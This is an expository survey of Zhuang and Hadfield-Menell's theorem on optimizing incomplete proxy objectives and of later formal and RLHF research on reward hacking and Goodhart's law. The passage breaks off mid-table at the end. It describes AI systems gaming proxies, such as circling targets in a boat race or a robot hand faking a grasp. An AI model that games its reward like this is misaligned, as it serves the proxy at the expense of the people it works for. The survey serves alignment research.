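# How research on Goodhart's law and reward hacking has used Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's "Consequences of Misaligned AI"

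## What did Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* is a theoretical paper that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of the University of California, Berkeley, presented at NeurIPS 2020. It studies AI systems that pursue an objective written by a principal, the person or organisation whose goals the system ought to serve. The written objective is only a proxy for those goals, since hardly anyone can list everything they value in a form a machine can optimize. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when that incompleteness does serious damage. Their main theorem gives conditions under which fully optimizing the proxy lowers the principal's utility below any given level.

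Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. He claimed that a pattern found in past data will usually break down once policymakers use it "for control purposes", as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. If a teacher drills a class in test-taking, for instance, the scores go up but become a worse guide to what the pupils know.

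Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Manheim and Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, selecting hard on the proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate on ordinary days but read too low in a hurricane, when the wind exceeds its design limit. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with other goals. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

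Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no noise. The damage comes entirely from what the proxy leaves out, so the nearest of the four mechanisms is probably the extremal one. Noise can also do harm on its own, depending on its distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, normally distributed noise has only a weak effect, but noise with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's makes the goal and the measure negatively correlated among the top scores.

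In machine learning, reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a well-known case in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system got a high score by circling the targets without finishing the race. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term more narrowly, for optimization that exploits loopholes in a reward function. They list it alongside "negative side effects", where designers leave out a feature they wrongly thought was irrelevant. Their theorem is about such omissions, but it also counts as a result about reward hacking under the broader definition.

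The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the idea behind the theorem informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge.org. He warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values, which is bad if anyone cares about those variables. In the reviews NeurIPS published for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer quoted this warning and welcomed the paper as its formal version.

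### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes, each measuring something the principal values. The principal's true utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, stops all the attributes from rising at once. The function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of the available resources. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i.

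The principal can change the world only through a robot, which is the paper's word for any AI system. The robot receives a proxy utility Ũ that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the rest are called the omitted attributes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economics of contracts to explain why even a sensible designer would omit some: people don't think of every contingency, engineering costs money, and nobody yet knows how to put some things into a reward function. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

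The robot then moves the world from an initial state along a continuous path of feasible states. It optimizes completely, meaning that proxy utility approaches the highest value any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The model has no other assumptions about the robot, which can take any route and use any algorithm. The principal knows in advance only that the proxy will go up.

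### The two theorems on overoptimization

Theorem 1 applies when s(t) converges to a final state. In that state, every attribute k that the proxy omits is at its lower bound, s_k = b_k.

The proof is short. Suppose some omitted attribute ended above its floor. Because C is strictly increasing, lowering that attribute slightly would free some budget, which the robot could use to increase a proxy attribute. This would raise the proxy score, so the final state was not the best available, which contradicts complete optimization.

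Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this is unsurprising and might not even be bad for the principal. An omitted attribute could matter so little, or have such an acceptable minimum value, that gains elsewhere make up for losing it. Theorem 2 addresses when the loss outweighs those gains.

It needs one definition. Optimization is u-costly, for a given utility level u, if complete optimization of the proxy is bound to bring true utility down to u or below. (If the proxy keeps touching its best value without settling there, true utility only has to keep dipping that low.) The theorem then says that two statements are equivalent:

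1. For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

Compact means closed and bounded. Continuity already makes the set closed, so compactness adds only that it is bounded, which means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or gives the principal utility below u. The set in the first statement ignores the floors, so it describes how the budget and the principal's preferences would interact if attributes could fall without limit.

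To get from the first statement to the second, fix a level u and consider the feasible states with utility at least u. By compactness, one of them, m, has the highest proxy score. As in the proof of Theorem 1, lowering omitted attribute k slightly from its value at m and using the freed budget to raise a proxy attribute gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score than m. A robot that optimizes completely must therefore eventually score above m too, and any state that scores above m has utility below u. The argument needs the low floor so that there is room to lower attribute k.

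For the other direction, suppose that for some u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is not compact. Then the set extends to infinity along some attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that keeps rising farther out in this set, and a path that keeps returning to those distant states. A robot on this path optimizes the proxy completely, yet true utility repeatedly returns to at least u.

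The compactness condition is demanding because it can hold only if the principal's utility can fall without limit. If the utility has a lower bound, setting u equal to that bound makes the set contain every feasible state. With the floors ignored, the feasible states extend downward forever, so the set is unbounded and the condition fails.

### An example with numbers

In an example with two attributes, x and y, U = x + y and the constraint is e^x + e^y ≤ 2. The starting state, (0, 0), uses the whole budget and is the best feasible state, with U = 0. The proxy is x alone.

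The robot raises x and pays for it with y until y reaches its floor b. At that point x = ln(2 − e^b).

| Floor for y | Final x (the proxy) | Final U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.623 | −1.38 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |
| −100 | 0.693 | −99.31 |

The proxy can gain at most ln 2, about 0.69, and nearly all of that gain comes early. Moving y from −5 to −10 loses the principal five units of y and adds only about 0.003 units of x. A complete optimizer still makes this trade because the proxy gives y no weight.

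The compactness condition holds here because both attributes have to stay below ln 2. If x + y is at least u, neither can be lower than u − ln 2, so the set fits inside a square.

A different starting point, (−1, 0.49), shows the rise and fall in true utility that people call overoptimization. The budget is also used up there, and U is −0.51. Raising x increases true utility until the state reaches (0, 0), after which every further gain in the proxy lowers it.

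If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0 and everything else stays the same, the robot ends at (5, −5) with a floor of −5 and at (10, −10) with a floor of −10. U is 0 in both cases. The omitted attribute still goes to its floor, as Theorem 1 requires, but each unit decrease in y allows a full unit increase in x, so using the full budget doesn't reduce the principal's utility. The compactness condition fails because the states with x + y between u and 0 form an unbounded strip.

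### How low is "arbitrarily low"?

Theorem 2 implies that for any utility level u, there is some floor low enough for utility to fall below u. In the exponential example, a floor of −101 is low enough to bring utility below −100. The theorem does not imply that utility falls below every level in a single world with fixed floors. If those floors are finite, the loss is also finite, because U increases in every attribute and so no state is worse than the one with every attribute at its floor.

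Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this result more loosely in their introduction, where they say that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy, from any starting state, eventually leaves the principal "arbitrarily worse off". In a podcast interview the following year, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell said more carefully that either some features hit a minimum, or overall utility falls without bound if the environment sets no limits. The exponential example shows both outcomes. If y has a floor, U stops at a definite value, but without one, x approaches ln 2 while y falls forever.

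So the theorem takes as given how bad a neglected attribute can get, and someone would have to find that out separately for any real system.

### Which preferences and budgets lead to trouble

Compactness is awkward to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer an easier test. It uses the sensitivity of an attribute, which they define as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i). This is roughly the utility gained by putting a little more of the budget into attribute i. Sensitivity falls if the principal values each extra unit less than the last (diminishing marginal utility), or if each extra unit takes more of the budget than the last (rising opportunity cost).

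Proposition 1 states that the compactness condition holds if three things are true. First, the sensitivity of every attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. Second, U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of functions that depend on one attribute each. Third, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exponential example satisfies the first two parts, since the sensitivity of x is e^(−x), but not the third, because the marginal cost of y is e^y, which shrinks toward zero as y falls. The set is still compact. In the linear example, the sensitivities stay at 1 however large x gets, so the first part fails, and the compactness condition fails too.

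### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. True utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The attributes' squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the paper's plot, true utility rises, then flattens and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the same happens for every pair of proxy attributes, because the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

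If the proxy is the sum of its two attributes, its best feasible state is about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where true utility is about 14.1. The best feasible state for the principal is (5, 5, 5, 5), with utility 20. From a start with plenty of diversity and well-being, such as (2, 4, 6, 6), optimizing the proxy lowers utility from 18 to 14.1. This loss looks realistic, but it is far from unbounded. From a poor start such as (1, 1, 1, 1), the same optimization raises utility from 4 to 14.1.

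Lower floors would not change any of this. The square of an attribute grows again below zero, so pushing diversity down to −3 would use up budget instead of freeing it. Because the constraint function isn't strictly increasing there, the example satisfies the model's assumptions only for non-negative values, and for those U never drops below 0. The example does show overoptimization, where past some point more of the proxy means less of what the principal wanted. The exponential constraint better illustrates the "arbitrarily low" part of the theorem.

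### Remedies

In the second half of the paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell change the set-up to see what would help. They keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth.

Their first remedy is a robot that holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. Proposition 2 then follows almost by definition. If the proxy is U with the omitted attributes frozen, it equals true utility in every state the robot can reach. In the exponential example, a robot that starts at (−1, −1) and leaves y alone can raise x to about 0.49. This raises U from −2 to about −0.51, so the principal gains but doesn't reach the best possible value of 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to build a machine that avoids disturbing a large and unknown set of attributes.

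The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The principal checks the state at regular intervals and either issues a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the principal can react. The best guarantee the principal can get is therefore a gain of zero, by switching the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

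Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption of efficiency: the robot may reduce an omitted attribute only when doing so increases the proxy. They then prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the strictly highest sensitivities at the current state, any efficient increase in the proxy within some neighbourhood of that state also increases true utility. This is because the robot moves resources from attributes the principal values less at the margin to ones the principal values more. At (−1, 0.49) in the exponential example, the sensitivity of x is about 2.7 and that of y about 0.6, so x is a good proxy there. At (0, 0) both sensitivities equal 1, and the robot should stop increasing x.

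Proposition 4 combines these local steps into a sequence. If the robot moves slowly enough that it cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between two check-ins, utility rises at every step until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. This requires the principal to know the sensitivities, which one NeurIPS reviewer considered unrealistic.

Neither remedy alone is sure to reach the best state, so Proposition 5 combines them. At each check-in the principal puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute into the proxy, and the robot holds all the others constant. Utility never falls, and it stops rising only when the budget is used up and all sensitivities are equal, which is the true optimum under the concavity and convexity assumptions. In the recommendation example, the robot starts from (2, 4, 6, 6) and first optimizes ad revenue and diversity together, which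 brings both to about 4.9 and utility to 19.8. It then does the same with engagement quality and well-being, which settle at about 5.1 each. After these two rounds, utility is 19.996 out of a possible 20.

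## How do formal theories of reward hacking use the result?

Researchers who formalize reward hacking mostly cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in a sentence or two and then build a different model. For example, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) report the earlier paper's result that optimizing a proxy based on only some of the relevant features can lead to arbitrarily low true reward "under suitable assumptions". In their terms, a proxy that leaves features out looks like a legitimate simplification of the true reward but is highly hackable.

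Skalse and colleagues then say that the result applies only to environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. That is roughly the sufficient condition in Proposition 1, but Theorem 2 rests on the more general compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also wrote "either" and "or" where Skalse and colleagues have "and". The difference matters in the exponential example, where U = x + y. Marginal utility is constant and only the opportunity cost rises, yet the theorem still applies.

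Skalse and colleagues are right that the theorem needs special preferences and budgets. They wanted a result that holds without such conditions in any finite Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent picks an action in each state and collects rewards, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Hackable pairs

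Take two reward functions and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under each, with later rewards discounted. The two functions are a hackable pair if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreements. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order are therefore unhackable, and so is any pair in which one function gives every policy the same score (a "trivial" reward). Skalse and colleagues asked whether there are more interesting cases.

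Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point per room. If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. When one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it leads by at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only one point, so counting it can produce a tie but can't reverse the ranking. If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy [1, 0, 0] ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points). The true reward reverses that ranking, with scores of 1 and 2, so this pair is hackable.

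An omission can be harmless, depending on how much the omitted things are worth. If the kitchen were worth 2 points, even [1, 1, 0] would be hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the kitchen alone.

The safe case also requires that the robot can't randomize. If it can, one policy might be to clean only the kitchen, and another to clean only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives these policies 0 and 0.5, while the true reward gives them 1 and 0.5. The proxy and true reward are then a hackable pair, because they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

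Theorem 1 in Skalse et al. generalizes this. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the full set must be equivalent, meaning that they rank all its policies identically. A set is open, roughly, if you can slightly change the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, and the resulting policy is still in the set.

The argument uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the visit counts. In an open set, the visit counts can move a little in every direction the environment allows. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, and neither is constant, then some small move raises one and lowers the other.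 The policies before and after that move are the pair that the definition requires.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies whose proxy score is close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets also contains an open set.

For finite policy sets, however, Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable but not equivalent, provided the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually rotating the original reward towards one that reverses some ranking. Just before the first reversal, at least two policies that the original reward ranks differently must tie, and the reward at that point reverses none of the original rankings. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and a designer who leaves out features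 may well end up with a different one, as [1, 0, 0] shows.

### Possible misordering and guaranteed loss

A hackable proxy can still be worth optimizing. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy [1, 0, 0], which counts only the attic, cleans the attic and earns at least 1 point of true reward, compared with 0 if it is left off. It gains nothing by making the other rooms dirtier. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the robot gains by reducing what the proxy omits, because this frees shared resources for what the proxy includes.

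Hackability requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, however small the disagreement and however unlikely training is to find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 instead describes where complete optimization must end up. The loss in that theorem can exceed any given level if the floor is low enough, but only in a resource economy that meets the compactness condition. A finite Markov decision process with discounting always has a lowest possible total reward, so its losses are bounded.

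Neither theorem implies the other. But if the robot moves the world to a state with a higher proxy score and lower true utility, the old and new states are a misordered pair, so a guaranteed loss of this kind implies misordering. The converse doesn't hold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism of hackability, since knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy that results from optimizing it is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic.

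Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition is symmetric, so it also counts complex behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is little cause for concern. Elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". That follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee that the true reward never falls.

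### Goodhart's law as geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which Joar Skalse also co-wrote, examines how often the true reward falls. It summarizes the 2020 theorem more cautiously, saying that optimizing a proxy with missing features "in some cases may be arbitrarily bad, given certain assumptions". This is correct, but it leaves out the strongest part of the theorem, which is that under those assumptions the loss occurs for every incomplete proxy, whatever route the robot takes.

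Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law without assuming that the proxy omits an attribute. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

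If training starts inside the polytope and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to move along it. The direction along that face that most increases the proxy may decrease the true reward. The path turns again at each new face, and each turn brings another risk that the true reward will fall.

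For example, suppose an agent has a single state and three actions, A, B and C. The true reward is 1 for C and 0 for the others, while the proxy reward is 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. At the start of training, the agent chooses each action a third of the time.

| Stage | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
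| A reaches zero | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At first, the probabilities of B and C can both rise as the probability of A falls. Once A's probability reaches zero, B's can rise only if C's falls. The fixed total probability acts as a limit, like the resource budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and true reward rises and then falls in the same way. But here the proxy gives C a positive weight, though too small a one, and true reward falls no lower than zero.

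To see how common such declines are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random ones with up to 512 states. In each they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the values in both to zero. One served as the true reward, and the proxies were blends of the two in varying proportions. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength and checked whether the true reward ever dropped from its peak.

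"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports that optimizing a proxy harder eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of its experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all. The paper describes this effect as common but not universal, which is fairer than the claim in its introduction that the effect occurs "with high probability". The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often omitting a feature from a reward is harmful, because the proxies were made by blending random rewards, not by deleting features of the true reward. It also counts any drop, however small.

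The geometry suggests early stopping as a remedy if the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector's projection onto the space of visit counts. In the three-action example, the angle is about 79 degrees and the threshold is 2.12. The gain is 2.16 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so training stops at the turn and keeps the true reward at 0.40.

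The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It also requires a bound on the angle, and its guarantee does not hold if that bound is wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy has a similar requirement, because the principal must know the sensitivities.

### Comparing with a base policy

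Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair is too restrictive, since in practice only a rescaled copy of the true reward would count as unhackable. They do not cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but their own definition is closer to the 2020 theorem than Skalse and colleagues' is, because it concerns the outcome of optimization.

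The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does.

The second part fits the content-recommendation example well if the starting state is the baseline. Optimizing ad revenue and engagement would count as hacking from the good starting point, where it lowers utility, but not from the poor one, where it raises utility.

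In one of their test environments, a policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated COVID-19 pandemic, and the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. The base policy had a true reward of −12.3, and optimizing the proxy without restraint lowered it to −29.6. This large loss is what you would expect if optimization sacrificed the omitted attribute for gains elsewhere, but a simulator with fixed scores cannot show whether utility can fall arbitrarily low.

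Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might fall. The bound does not apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does.

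The practical lesson is to penalize distance from the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to −10.2, somewhat above the base policy's. A policy trained on the true reward reached −2.7, so the penalty achieved less than half of the possible gain.

### Formal work from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers study closely related problems without citing the theorem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly optimize a proxy, ask for preferences between the resulting behaviour and a reference policy's, and correct the proxy. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy, but the formal guarantees use the definitions of Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences,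 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the optimized policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The corrected proxy is then unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only over a set containing those two policies. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also cites Skalse and colleagues for the definition of reward hacking.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a proxy can fail badly by rewarding something extra. Its example has a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. The agent rarely escapes the common state, and it returns there after each visit to the goal.

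Suppose M = 20 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average true reward of about 0.19 per step. Let the proxy wrongly give the stepping stone 1 point, one twentieth of the goal's value. Staying on the stepping stone then earns 1 point of proxy reward per step, compared with about 0.21 for moving on. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

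The same three researchers do cite the theorem a year later, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They take no mathematics from it, but list it among works that describe scenarios where reward hacking may be catastrophic, and add that it is unclear whether those scenarios are "easily avoidable". The complaint is reasonable, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies avoid the loss in theory.

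Their model has no attributes or shared budget, and true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the performance of a highly capable agent that optimizes a reward unrelated to what the designer wants.

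They then give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The danger again comes from optimizing too well, but here "catastrophic" means below a fixed threshold rather than arbitrarily bad.

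Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of the theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They describe it as giving conditions under which every proxy that misses one attribute is catastrophic, which they define as meaning that optimizing the proxy drives human value towards its lowest possible level. This description is too strong when the floors are finite. In the exponential example with both floors at −5, the worst state has utility −10, but optimizing x ends at a utility of −4.31.

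Their weaker notion of an η-catastrophic proxy is a better match. Optimizing such a proxy is guaranteed to bring expected human value down to η or below in the limit, which is very close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call u-costly.

Their simplest model has finitely many states, and training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of them. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, this guarantee allows a catastrophic proxy exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states. At that threshold the agent can be wrong about one state, which is enough because it could give the worst state the top score.

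They illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and therefore four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one is a crash. An agent that assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1 has an error rate of 25% and will cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent that is wrong only about the crash has an error rate of less than 0.1%. The result shows that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

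Cross and colleagues also build a model with attributes, similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. They are responding to Neth, who reviewed the theorem in 2026 and argued that it covers too few types of proxy, since a simplified objective can still take some account of every attribute. In their model, the agent's values must depend on all the attributes that humans care about, and they find a condition under which catastrophic proxies still exist. This extends the worry to proxies that omit nothing, but only to some of them, whereas the 2020 theorem covers every incomplete proxy.

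## What role does it play in work on RLHF and in alignment surveys?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. RLHF also optimizes a proxy by design, so it might cause the losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The main studies of those losses cite the 2020 paper only briefly and draw their evidence from their own experiments and proofs.

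### How overoptimization arises

Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and people choose the better response in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score R. They usually assume that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

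so if A leads by one point, people should choose it 73% of the time.

Next, the developers train the language model, now called the policy, to maximize

average R − λ × KL.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(R/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, an extra point of reward makes a response about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

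The reward model was trained only on responses like the starting model's. A smaller λ lets the policy move farther from those responses. As it does, the scores become less reliable, and training favours responses that score too high by mistake.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which served as the true reward.

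They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

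Larger proxies reduced the decline. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit scaling law for the amount of data. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked.

The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training converge sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

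They also print sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top response was a ramble about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. So results for a single question can depart from the average curve. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

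### How Gao and colleagues use the theorem

Gao and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell twice, first when explaining why the gold score falls. They expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the fall. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They expect this because simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy still brings half a point of gold on average.

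They add that this can also be seen as a proxy that fails to depend on relevant features. This "bears resemblance" to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting, where such a failure leads to unbounded loss "under certain conditions", whatever the optimization method. They cite the 2020 paper again in their review of related work, saying that its toy environments produced very similar curves.

Gao and colleagues call this only a resemblance, and they mention that the theorem has conditions without listing them. Similar curves are weak evidence of a similar cause, because in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric analysis, true reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy omits nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, makes the general point that symptoms alone don't identify which kind of Goodhart failure has occurred.

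The experiment also excludes what is probably RLHF's closest equivalent to an omitted attribute, something people value but human raters can't see or don't notice. Everything the gold model values can affect its labels, so a good enough proxy could learn all of it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture this second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

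They also write that the falling term in their formulas gives an unbounded loss of utility in the limit. This is a property of the fitted curves. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so one has the lowest gold score and the loss is bounded, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the floors are finite.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can prevent such losses. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and show that the answer depends on how often the error takes extreme values. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a huge proxy reward by very rarely producing extremely overrated outputs.

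For example, suppose that under the starting model the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The table compares this with a light-tailed error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t). In each row the new policy raises the average error, and so the proxy reward, by at least 10.

| Outputs the policy favours | How often | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 10 nats |
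| Error above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

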